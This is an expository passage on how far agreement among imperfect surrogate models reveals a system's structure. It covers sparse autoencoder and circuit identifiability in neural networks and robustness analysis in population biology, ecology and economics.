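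For surrogates, the analyst could plant an interaction of strength c in the network x₁ + x₂ + cx₁x₂ and fit each family as usual. The additive family cannot detect the interaction at any strength. In the family with a product term, the surrogates within tolerance all have a positive interaction only if c is above √(2τ/(1 − τ)), where τ is the tolerance as a share of the output variance. This threshold is 0.14 at a tolerance of 1 per cent and 0.32 at 5 per cent, so the planted interaction of 0.3 is detectable at 1 per cent but not at 5 per cent. Reporting the weakest structure that the method can detect lets readers see how much a negative result rules out.

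The analyst should also include test cases built without the property. An additive network, which has no interactions, would reveal that trees with three leaves show interactions whether or not the network has any. A test using only networks with interactions would miss this. Research on networks' inner workings uses randomised networks as controls for a similar purpose.

Passing these tests shows that a family can detect a property under the planted conditions, but a trained network may contain that property in a weaker form, spread over many inputs or limited to rare ones. A family that detects a clean product of two inputs may miss an interaction among five. The analyst can also plant only structures that someone has thought of.

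## Shared structure in surrogates of a network's inner working

The surrogates described so far imitate a network's outputs, but surrogates can also imitate the computation that produces them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies this computation, often use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activity as a sum of a few features at a time. They also look for circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce one of its behaviours. Many autoencoders and circuits can fit the same network about equally well, so researchers again have to ask what the good fits share.

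### Sparse autoencoders and their fidelity

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector h, which changes from layer to layer. The individual entries of h are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder approximates h by adding up directions from a large dictionary:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F.

The vector b is the same for every token. Researchers in this field use "feature" to mean a direction dᵢ together with its coefficient zᵢ, not an input. An encoder computes zᵢ by measuring h along a separate encoder direction, and sets it to zero if the result is too low. Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ while keeping most coefficients at zero. ReLU autoencoders do the latter by penalising the sum of the coefficients, and TopK autoencoders by keeping only the k largest.

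One measure of an autoencoder's fidelity is explained variance, the R² between the activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. Another is how much worse the model predicts the next token when ĥ replaces h.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether training finds the same features every time. They trained TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each shared 42 per cent. When they trained nine on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added autoencoders, and a curve that levels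 off above zero fitted the trend much better than one that falls to zero.

They attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which has many local optima. Unlike a least-squares fit of a linear surrogate, training can therefore stop at a different solution for each seed.

Some features that appear in only one autoencoder are meaningful. One such Pythia feature responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model's description of it scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting which texts activate it. Its nearest counterpart in the second autoencoder points in an almost unrelated direction and responds to characters embedded in longer words. An analyst who kept only features found in both runs would lose the citation feature.

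### How matching sets the answer

The features of an autoencoder have no fixed order, so comparing two autoencoders has to begin by pairing their features. Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Paulo and Belrose run the algorithm separately on the encoder directions and the decoder directions (the dᵢ), and count a feature as shared if it gets the same partner both times and both cosines are at least 0.7.

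A small example shows how much can depend on that threshold. Suppose one dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another contains (−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (2, 2, −1)/3. The second is a rotated copy of the first, and both span the same space. If activations point in every direction equally often, the two dictionaries are equally sparse and have the same error. In the best pairing, each feature has a cosine of 2/3 with its partner. Raising the threshold from 0.66 to 0.67 therefore takes the dictionaries from sharing all their features to sharing none.

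The cosine threshold of 0.7 determines how different two features can be and still count as the same, much as the tolerance does for fidelity. Chance matches are a lesser concern, because random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, have cosines that typically differ from zero by only about 0.04.

The share of features that count as matched also depends on the rest of the matching rule. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits. In one set-up, 48 per cent of features had a decoder vector whose cosine similarity with one from another run was above 0.7, but fewer than 2 per cent met Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule.

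Jedryszek and Crook also raised agreement by penalising large weights during training. On the small model Pythia 70M, this increased the shared fraction of live features from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But with 40 active features per token, the penalty also reduced the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared features rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, and Paulo and Belrose had also found that smaller dictionaries agree more. In any surrogate family, restricting what training can produce may increase agreement without revealing more about the network.

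### Stable features and reproducible subspaces

Two autoencoders can disagree because one has missed something or because they describe the same thing with different directions. To find out which, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. For every feature of one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction whose cosine with that feature's direction was at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if at least 95 per cent of the other autoencoders had a match, and unstable if at most 5 per cent did. About 52 per cent of features were stable and 10 per cent unstable.

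Their matching rule lets several features share one partner, but one-to-one matching gave nearly the same result. Raising the cosine threshold reduced the stable share for every type of autoencoder they tried but did not change the ranking of the types. ReLU autoencoders were the most stable. At similar sparsity, 81 per cent of their features were stable, but they explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for TopK. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8 per cent.

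The stable features account for most of what the autoencoder reconstructs. Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen stable features and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable ones damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. However, a typical unstable feature is active on only about one token in 550, so it could matter a great deal on those tokens and hardly affect the average damage. Automatic descriptions of the unstable features mostly mention spelling. The word "substring" appears in 39 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

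The directions of unstable features also have a common structure. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they fill, is about 59 to 65 per cent of the available number, compared with 80 per cent for stable features. The main directions of one autoencoder's unstable features explain another autoencoder's unstable features almost as well as that autoencoder's own main directions do. Some of this overlap is expected by chance, because a subspace with 60 per cent of the dimensions captures on average 60 per cent of a random direction's squared length. More specific evidence comes from a classifier trained to tell unstable directions from others in one autoencoder, which did so almost as well in another.

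To show how a shared subspace could produce unstable features, Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dictionary of 100 directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were generic, and the other twenty lay in one plane. They summed eight directions to make each artificial activation, then trained autoencoders on the activations with different seeds. The generic directions reappeared almost every time, but those in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time, although the autoencoders recovered much of the plane. At a matching threshold of 0.7, four evenly spaced directions would match every direction in a plane. The low rate therefore suggests that the autoencoders used few features for the plane or mixed it with directions outside it.

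The experiment shows that shared planes can produce this pattern, but Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way.

They also used the repeated runs to build a more reproducible autoencoder. They pooled the decoder directions from many runs, dropped near-duplicates, and estimated how often each remaining direction reappeared. The 16,384 most frequent became the starting dictionary of a new autoencoder, which they trained briefly on about 2 million tokens. The new autoencoder explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features. An autoencoder that started from the least frequent directions did worse than one that started from random weights and had the same brief training.

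Like stability selection, this method favours what recurs, so the starting dictionary is stable partly because of how it was selected. The brief training then moved some features towards less reproducible directions. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that such directions help reconstruct the activations. If so, a dictionary limited to stable features would lose some fidelity.

### Matched features with different effects

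Similar directions do not guarantee that two features do the same thing, because their encoders may activate them on different inputs. Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this by ablating features, that is, subtracting a feature's contribution from the activations and running the rest of the network. Li ablated a feature from one autoencoder and, separately, its match from another, then compared the two changes in the network's output. Li counted the effects as matching if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

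Li studied DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. In each of three settings, he trained five ReLU autoencoders, sampled 128 features from each, and matched every sampled feature to one in each of the other four autoencoders. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

| Network and layer | Features per autoencoder | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs with matching effects |
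|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 304 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 1,057 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 1,790 |

The share of pairs with matching effects ranges from 12 to 70 per cent. It depends on both the network and Li's tolerance. At DINOv2 layer 6, it is 7.5 per cent with a tolerance of 0.1 and 16.3 per cent with a tolerance of 0.5. In that setting, 208 of the 512 pairs that pass the usual cosine threshold have different effects.

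The algebra explains why 0.7 is too lenient for this purpose. Let c be the cosine between two decoder directions, ρ the cosine between the features' coefficients across all tokens, and r the ratio of the coefficients' overall sizes. The squared difference between the features' contributions, relative to the first, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

For given c and ρ, this is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². It can be 0.25 or less only if cρ is at least 0.87, so a pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 fails even if both features are active on exactly the same tokens. The formula describes the layer where the ablation takes place, but in each setting it also correctly predicted the result at the network's output for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs. One of these exceptions persisted on new images, so a study that depends on the final effect still has to measure it.

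Li's results complicate the idea that unmatched features describe a shared subspace in different coordinates. He tried to reproduce each ablation with a weighted combination of all the features in the other autoencoder. Among pairs without a close match, this succeeded in at most 11 of the hundreds or thousands of cases in each setting. The three-dimensional dictionaries above show how such a reproduction can fail even when two dictionaries cover the same space. Each feature switches on for a different set of activations, so no fixed weighting of the second dictionary's contributions reproduces a feature of the first. A shared subspace is therefore not enough for features to have interchangeable effects. Li did not measure whether his autoencoders shared subspaces, and he used different networks and a different type of autoencoder from Gerasimov and colleagues.

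Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, claim that the effects of ablating features can be stable even when the features themselves are not. They studied networks trained to solve differential equations, such as the one for heat flow. Autoencoders trained on the same network with different seeds shared only 1 to 2 per cent of their features at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. For features that track a physical quantity, such as a temperature gradient, they measured the smallest fraction of space and time that contained 80 per cent of an ablation's effect, and they report that this fraction varied little.

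The evidence for that claim is weak. The paper compares separately trained physics networks with one autoencoder each, so it does not test whether two autoencoders of the same network agree. It reports a spread below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table it cites lists spreads from 0.11 to 0.33. The features also feed directly into a linear output layer, so ablating a feature has the largest effect where that feature is most active. Training for sparsity limits where features are active, which could make their effects look localised in any network. For four of the six equations, the effects of the chosen features were less localised, by the paper's definition, than those of equally active features that do not track the quantity.

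### Circuits in small networks

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections. To test its fidelity, an analyst ablates everything outside it, for example by setting those activations to zero, and compares the output with the full network's. For language models, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predicted probabilities.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively for such explanations in toy networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that they found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in networks with random weights. Many incompatible circuits remained after they kept only those that were faithful and minimal, meaning that no component could be left out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes the result as a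 many-to-many relationship, in which one algorithm can fit several circuits and vice versa.

Even a network with two hidden units can have several equally faithful circuits. Suppose each unit, h₁ and h₂, outputs 1 when conditions A and B both hold and 0 otherwise, and the network returns "yes" if at least one unit outputs 1. With h₂ set to zero, h₁ alone gives the right answer on every input, and so does h₂ with h₁ set to zero. The network therefore has three faithful circuits: h₁, h₂ and the pair. The first two are minimal, and because the units are interchangeable, we cannot choose between them by simplicity. With ten such units, there would be 1,023 faithful circuits, ten of them minimal.

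*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, because several mechanisms are each sufficient for the behaviour. It also occurs in large networks, where ablating one component may have little effect because others compensate. Each of the three circuits contains h₁ or h₂, but neither is in all three.

### Queries, explanations and discrepancy

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts autoencoders, circuits and other explanations into one framework. The analyst has to specify three things: a distribution μ of queries about the network, a set E of admissible explanations, and a discrepancy D between the explanation's answer and the network's. A query can ask what the network returns for some input, or what it would return if a certain activation were set to zero. The risk of an explanation e is its average discrepancy,

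L(e) = E[ D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q) ],

where the average is over queries q drawn from μ. The mismatch used for S(ε) is the special case in which every query asks for the output at some input and D is the squared difference. The lowest risk that any explanation in E achieves corresponds to m*, the mismatch of the best surrogate. If it is high, no admissible explanation is adequate.

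The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest risk, apart from differences the analyst has agreed to ignore, such as the order of an autoencoder's features. If several explanations are tied, the paper recommends reporting all of them, the equivalence class, instead of picking one arbitrarily. With limited data, the analyst reports a confidence set. Unlike S(ε), this set narrows to the explanations tied for best as the data grow.

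Better interventions can shrink the equivalence class. The table shows what the network and each circuit would return when A and B both hold.

| Query | Network | h₁ alone | h₂ alone | Both units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Set h₁ to zero | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Set h₂ to zero | yes | yes | no | yes |

All three circuits answer the first query correctly, but only the circuit with both units answers all three queries correctly. In general, if some explanation answers every query exactly, adding queries can remove explanations from the set that answers them all exactly but cannot add any, because an explanation that has failed one query stays excluded however it answers the others.

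This does not hold for explanations that only have to meet a tolerance, because adding easy queries can lower the error rate. In the table, h₁ alone is wrong on one query in three. Adding seven queries that it answers correctly lowers its error rate to one in ten, which would pass a tolerance of 20 per cent. An analyst who uses a tolerance should therefore report the mismatch separately for each type of query.

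A common way to test an explanation of a network is the interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input but replaces an internal activation with its value from another input. An explanation scores well if it predicts the resulting outputs, but two incompatible explanations can both score well. Further interventions might distinguish them, but running more takes more compute, and the analyst may not know in advance which ones will work.

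Other ambiguities arise because the set of admissible explanations is too flexible, as when an autoencoder can fit the same activations with many different dictionaries. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this underspecification and recommends restricting that set, for instance by penalising complexity. Jedryszek and Crook's weight penalty is one such restriction.

### Randomised networks as controls

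The title *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that did not correct for its large number of tests found activity that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Interpretability methods can fail in a similar way. The paper describes a version of the language model BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. A simple classifier trained on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still predicted, to some extent, whether each one was positive or negative.

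The remedy is to run the same analysis on a network that lacks the mechanism in question. The analyst can randomise all the weights, reinitialise one block of layers or use an early checkpoint from training. Each control answers a different question. Reinitialising one block, for example, tests whether the finding depends on what that block learned. To get a p-value, the analyst repeats the analysis on B randomised networks and counts how many give a result at least as strong as the real one:

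p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomised networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

Agreement between seeds does well on this test. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply over a wide range of cosine thresholds, while the share for the trained model remained large. Automatic descriptions of the random model's features could still score highly, so an analyst who relied on those scores alone might not have noticed that anything was wrong. Li's controls also support agreement between seeds. No ablation matched when he compared trained autoencoders with ones whose decoder directions stayed random, or when he shuffled the pairs.

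These results suggest that stable features reflect something the network learned in training. An analyst still needs interventions to determine whether the network's later layers use those features.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva test whether two networks implement the same algorithm, which they call interpretive equivalence, without first identifying the algorithm. Their method makes variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then checks whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an algorithm, the variant and the other network should each be closer about half the time. The resulting score, congruity, is 1 for an even split and 0 if one of them is always closer.

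They tested the method on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. All the networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, so their outputs barely distinguished them. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

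They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that models in the same family use the same circuit for this task, but that the two families use different circuits. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

The method does not fully avoid the identifiability problem, because making the variants requires a circuit. In the network with two redundant units, an analyst who took h₁ as the circuit could alter h₂, while one who took h₂ could alter h₁. They would generate different variants and might get different scores. The test with hand-written algorithms avoids this difficulty because Sun and Toneva knew how each network worked.

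### Realist and pragmatic readings

In these studies, good surrogates often share things such as a subspace that different dictionaries divide up differently, or the effect of an intervention, rather than individual features or components. Researchers disagree about what this implies about the network.

Realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, which research can discover. To a realist, an autoencoder's unstable features may be like coordinates, which depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, while the subspace they describe is real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic position but argues that realists need identifiability too, because nobody can claim to have found the true algorithm if the evidence fits several. A realist who treats the subspace, rather than the features, as real therefore has to show that the subspace is identifiable. Gerasimov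 and colleagues provide some evidence for this in GPT-2. But a subspace is a weaker explanation, since it leaves open which inputs activate which directions, and Li's ablations suggest that this matters for what a feature does.

Paulo and Belrose favour the pragmatic reading, in which an autoencoder's features are a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the network uses. A researcher who wants to change a network's behaviour can use any feature whose ablation has the desired effect, even if an autoencoder trained from another seed would lack that feature. There is still a right answer once the researcher has fixed the queries, the admissible explanations and the discrepancy, because the network determines how well each explanation does. Tests of usefulness also need controls, because a benchmark without them can give high scores to explanations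 of a random network.

The two readings differ most when an autoencoder lacks a feature someone is looking for. A pragmatist concludes only that this dictionary lacks the feature, and one trained from another seed may have it. A realist can look for the corresponding direction in the subspace that the autoencoders share, but finding it there is weak evidence if the subspace covers more than half of the available dimensions.

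## What agreement among false models proves

Since the 1960s, biologists and philosophers of science have debated what we learn when several models, each false in some respect, give the same result. They call the search for shared results robustness analysis.

### Levins's three models of niche breadth

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) argued that a complete model of an evolving community of species would need perhaps 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measured parameters, and that nobody could solve the equations or make sense of the solution. Biologists therefore have to simplify, and it isn't always obvious whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify it in different ways. He called a result a robust theorem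 if all the models led to something similar, and concluded that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

*Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* connects the phrase with old advice that left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers should find the truth where the papers' separate lies overlapped. It adds that Levins did not intend the method to guarantee true results.

Levins's main example is the theorem that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they do fairly well under a wide range of conditions. They also tend towards polymorphism, in which one population contains several genetic types. His first model has two kinds of condition, which occur with frequencies p and 1 − p. W₁ and W₂ are the population's average fitness in each, measured as offspring per individual. If both conditions are finely mixed in space, every individual meets both, and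 the population grows each generation by the factor pW₁ + (1 − p)W₂. If the conditions instead change from one generation to the next, the growth factors multiply over time, and the average factor per generation is W₁ᵖ × W₂¹⁻ᵖ.

Suppose the first condition occurs 60 per cent of the time. Type A has a fitness of 2 in the first condition and 0.5 in the second, and type B has the reverse.

| Population | Growth factor, conditions mixed in space | Growth factor, conditions varying over time |
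|---|---|---|
| Only A | 1.40 | 1.15 |
| Only B | 1.10 | 0.87 |
| Two-thirds A, one-third B | 1.30 | 1.28 |

When the conditions are mixed in space, the population does best with only specialists in the more common condition. When the conditions vary over time, a mixed population does better because a single bad generation reduces all later growth.

The second model replaces the two conditions with a continuous range and fixes the total fitness that a population can spread across that range. When conditions vary over time, the best population distributes its fitness in proportion to how often each condition occurs, so a more variable environment leads to a broader niche. Neither model includes inheritance, which might prevent a population from reaching the best mix. Levins therefore added a third model, with one gene in two versions, and found that sufficiently different conditions still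 favour a mixed population when the environment is uncertain.

These three models are not fully independent, because they all assume that growth in an uncertain environment depends on the average logarithm of fitness, which penalises bad generations heavily. That assumption explains much of their agreement.

Levins contrasted this theorem with a fragile one, that species with a higher intrinsic growth rate r have smaller average populations. Biologists can derive it from the logistic equation, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where x is the population and K is the number the environment can support. It also holds in a model of many predators and prey that has no such limit. But adding the term −px to the logistic equation, for deaths from outside predators, can reverse it. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. For K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, it is 500 when r is 0.2 and 800 when r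 is 0.5. Levins concluded that biologists could not assert the theorem as fact, even though two quite different models supported it.

### Wimsatt on independent means of detection

The philosopher William Wimsatt turned Levins's idea into a general account of scientific knowledge in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). In this account, scientists detect, measure or derive something in several independent ways, look for what stays the same, and then work out where and why the agreement breaks down. What stays the same is more likely to be real than an artefact of one method. For example, we are confident that an apple is on the table because we can see, touch and taste it.

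Wimsatt compared the reliability of different structures of argument. A chain of fallible steps is less reliable than any single step, because one mistake breaks it. Several independent methods that reach the same conclusion are more reliable together than any one alone, but shared errors limit the gain, as they do with surrogates.

Independence is easier to understand for measurements than for models. Sight and touch both respond to an apple, but through different physical processes. A mathematical model's result depends only on its assumptions, so deriving the result a second time adds no new observation of the world. *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* follows the philosopher James Woodward in distinguishing inferential robustness, in which scientists reach the same conclusion from data under different assumptions, from derivational robustness, in which different modelling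 assumptions imply the same result. Most of the dispute is about derivational robustness.

### Orzack and Sober's three cases

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that Levins seemed to offer a way to confirm claims about nature without observing it. They treated a robust theorem as a statement R that follows logically from each of the models M₁, …, Mₙ, and asked what we can conclude about R in three situations.

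| What we know about the models | What follows about R |
|---|---|
| At least one is true | R is true |
| All are false | Nothing |
| We don't know whether any is true | Nothing certain |

A true model cannot imply a false result, but a false model can imply either a true or a false one, and so can a hundred false models that agree. In practice, modellers usually work with models they know to be false, because the models contain idealisations. Weisberg (2005) adds in *Robustness Analysis* that we would not need robustness analysis if we knew all the models were true.

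Agreement can matter more in the third situation, provided that each model has some chance of being exactly true. Because R follows from every model, it is at least as probable as the claim that one of them is true. If three rival models each have a 20 per cent chance of being true, and at most one of them can be, R has a probability of at least 60 per cent. But for models that we know to be idealised, this minimum is zero.

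Orzack and Sober also questioned what "independent" means. Two statements are logically independent if the truth or falsity of one doesn't determine whether the other is true. Models with contrary assumptions, which modellers often want to compare, fail this test, because a population can't both grow exponentially without limit and level off at a maximum. It is also unclear how models could be statistically independent, since whether a set of assumptions implies R depends on mathematics, not chance. If the models are not independent, R may reflect something they share rather than a fact about nature. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, quotes the critics' verdict that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition".

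### Levins's reply

Levins (1993) replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* that the three cases miss the point because they classify whole models as true or false. Most scientific models are partly true and partly false, and the task is to find out what the true part implies.

He divided each model into a common core C, which biologists are confident of or want to test, and a variable part Vᵢ, which they add for convenience or because it may hold in some cases. If R follows from C together with V₁, from C together with V₂, and so on, then it follows from

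C and (V₁ or V₂ or … or Vₙ).

If the variable parts cover every possibility, at least one of them must hold, so R follows from C alone. Levins argued that even if they don't, a wider range of variable parts gives us more confidence that C implies R, at least in most cases. He admitted that such a result is "not very exciting" as mathematics, but thought it could be good biology.

Orzack and Sober had asked whether agreement shows that R is true, but this reply, which argues from C, shows at most that R depends on the core. Levins accepted that we need observation to choose the core and the plausible variable parts, and later to test the predictions. He described robustness analysis as a way to find out how much we can leave unknown and still understand a system.

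The derivation also depends on at least one variable part being true, since otherwise "V₁ or V₂ or V₃" is false. In the niche example, no real species lives in exactly two conditions, or has its whole response to them controlled by one gene with two versions. If every variable part is false, the derivation doesn't apply to any real species, and Levins's conclusion requires the further judgement that real species resemble the models closely enough for the same result to hold. Comparing more models can support that judgement but cannot replace it.

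### Weisberg and the Volterra principle

Weisberg accepts that Orzack and Sober's argument is valid for arbitrary models and results, but he replies that modellers look for results of a particular form. His main example comes from predator-prey models.

The simplest of these is the Lotka–Volterra model. V is the number of prey and P the number of predators. The prey grow at rate r, a is the rate at which each predator catches prey, b is the number of new predators per captured prey, and predators die at rate m:

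dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP.

The two populations rise and fall in endless cycles. To find their long-run averages, set both rates of change to zero, which gives

average P = r/a and average V = m/(ab).

The average number of predators therefore depends on the prey's growth rate, r, while the average number of prey depends on the predators' death rate, m. A general pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so on average there are fewer predators and more prey. Ecologists call this the Volterra principle. If the prey is an insect pest, spraying can increase its numbers.

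Weisberg asks whether the principle still holds when the model becomes more realistic. One variant limits the prey to a maximum population K. Another also limits how many prey one predator can catch. The table shows an example with r = 0.5, a = 0.01, b = 0.2, m = 0.2 and K = 500, and a maximum catch of 3 per predator in the last model. The pesticide lowers r by 0.1 and raises m by 0.1.

| Model | Average prey, before and after | Average predators, before and after | Predators per prey, before and after |
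|---|---|---|---|
| Lotka–Volterra | 100, 150 | 50, 40 | 0.50, 0.27 |
| With a limit on prey | 100, 150 | 40, 28 | 0.40, 0.19 |
| With limits on prey and catch | 122, 208 | 46, 32 | 0.38, 0.16 |

The endless cycles are not robust, because with these values even the first limit makes the populations settle at constant numbers. The effect of the pesticide remains in all three models.

Weisberg describes robustness analysis as four steps, some of which modellers can carry out at the same time:

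1. Examine a varied group of models for a shared result, the robust property.
2. Find the common structure that produces it in each model.
3. Interpret both as descriptions of something in the world, here populations and pesticides.
4. Vary the models further to find out what would break the link.

The result, which Weisberg calls a robust theorem, is that if the common structure is present, the robust property will occur, other things being equal. In this example, the common structure is that the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators, and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey.

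A change to that structure can reverse the prediction. Suppose a shortage of nesting sites holds the predators at 20, even after spraying, and the prey again have a limit of 500. The prey then settle at 500 × (1 − 0.2/r), which is 300 before the pesticide and 250 afterwards. Adding more models in which the prey control the predators would not have revealed this, so the analyst has to find out which structure the real population has.

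Weisberg argues that robustness analysis identifies the theorem but does not confirm it. The theorem's support comes from what he calls low-level confirmation, the evidence that this kind of mathematics can represent this kind of system. Ecologists have good reason to think that differential equations can describe growth and predation, so they can treat a mathematical consequence of the equations as a causal claim.

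To apply the theorem to a particular population, a biologist must also show that the population has the common structure and that nothing else interferes. Observation is the most reliable way. Weisberg suggests that where data are scarce, a sufficiently varied set of models with the common structure makes it very likely that the real system has it too. This is the weakest part of his account, because modellers put that structure into their models, often to make the equations manageable. All the models may share it only because of a habit of the field. His conditional theorem doesn't depend on this suggestion and is much easier to defend.

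### Shared assumptions in economics and biology

*Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010), by Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni, applies similar reasoning to economics. It separates substantive assumptions about causes from tractability assumptions, which economists make only to make the equations solvable. Its main example is a family of models that explain why industry concentrates in certain regions. The original model assumed a particular formula for consumers' preferences and treated transport costs as a share of the goods lost on the way. Later models changed these assumptions but still predicted concentration when transport was cheap enough. The paper concludes that such agreement can raise confidence in the result, because different false assumptions would be unlikely to lead to the same mistake.

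The argument requires the tractability assumptions to be independent. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* defines this to mean that, if a result R is true, the probability of deriving R with one tractability assumption does not depend on whether R can be derived with the other. Suppose R starts with a probability of 50 per cent, and each model yields R with probability 0.8 if R is true and 0.4 if it is false. If one model yields R, the probability of R rises to 67 per cent. If three models with independent errors all yield R, it rises to 89 per cent, but if the three always err together, it rises only to 67 per cent.

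Harris, in *Epistemic value of independent lies*, finds this condition implausible because models with the same causal assumptions are likely to yield the same results whether or not those results are true. Learning that one model yields R should therefore make us expect R from the next. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts that the condition fails for models that modellers have shown to be robust, and that agreement doesn't always justify the argument from unlikely coincidence.

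Lehtinen has since developed another defence that does not need the coincidence argument. He accepts that robustness adds no direct evidence for R, but points out that a model usually has many other results, some of which may be testable. If observations support those results, they also support the core assumptions behind them. Robustness analysis can then show that R, though untested itself, follows from the same core, so R gains some of that support.

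In *Buyer Beware* (2011), Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova object that modellers seldom vary all of their unrealistic assumptions. Some assumptions remain in every model, often because nobody knows how to solve the equations without them, and the shared result may depend on those assumptions. They conclude that robustness analysis helps scientists discover hypotheses but does not confirm them. For example, the three predator–prey models above all leave out the age of the animals and any delay between eating and breeding, and all assume that predators meet prey at random.

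Such agreement misled biologists about group selection, in which some groups of organisms survive or multiply better than others. From the 1960s, many models implied that it could rarely have much effect on evolution. In 1978 the biologist Michael Wade found that these models shared several assumptions unfavourable to group selection. One was that migrants from all groups enter a single pool, from which new groups form at random. The new groups then differ too little for selection between them to have much effect. In experiments with flour beetles, Wade had meanwhile found that selection between groups could produce large differences. In 1981 Wimsatt called this case an example of "pseudo-robustness", an apparent robustness that disappears once someone examines the shared assumptions.

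The dispute is partly about how much support counts as confirmation. *Strategies of model building in population genetics* defends robustness analysis as a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough". According to *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation*, Patrick Forber gives it the more modest role of narrowing the alternatives before scientists test them.

### Agreement that eliminates rival explanations

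Jonah Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) replaces independence with a different requirement. A new method or model adds support if it gives the same result when a rival explanation of the earlier results would have led us to expect a different one.

His account fits the early study of Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. When the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen moving in 1827, one possible explanation was that they were alive. Brown then tried powdered glass and stone, which moved the same way, so life could not be the general cause. More observations of pollen would not have tested that explanation. Later experiments ruled out others, such as currents in the liquid.

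The same reasoning applies to models. Suppose a model's result has a 40 per cent chance of following from the core, a 40 per cent chance of being an artefact of simplification A, and a 20 per cent chance of being an artefact of simplification B. If a second model without A yields the same result, A cannot be responsible, and the probability that the result follows from the core rises to 0.4/0.6, or 67 per cent. Ten more models that omit A but keep B would leave it at 67 per cent, but one model that omits both would show which of the two remaining explanations is correct.

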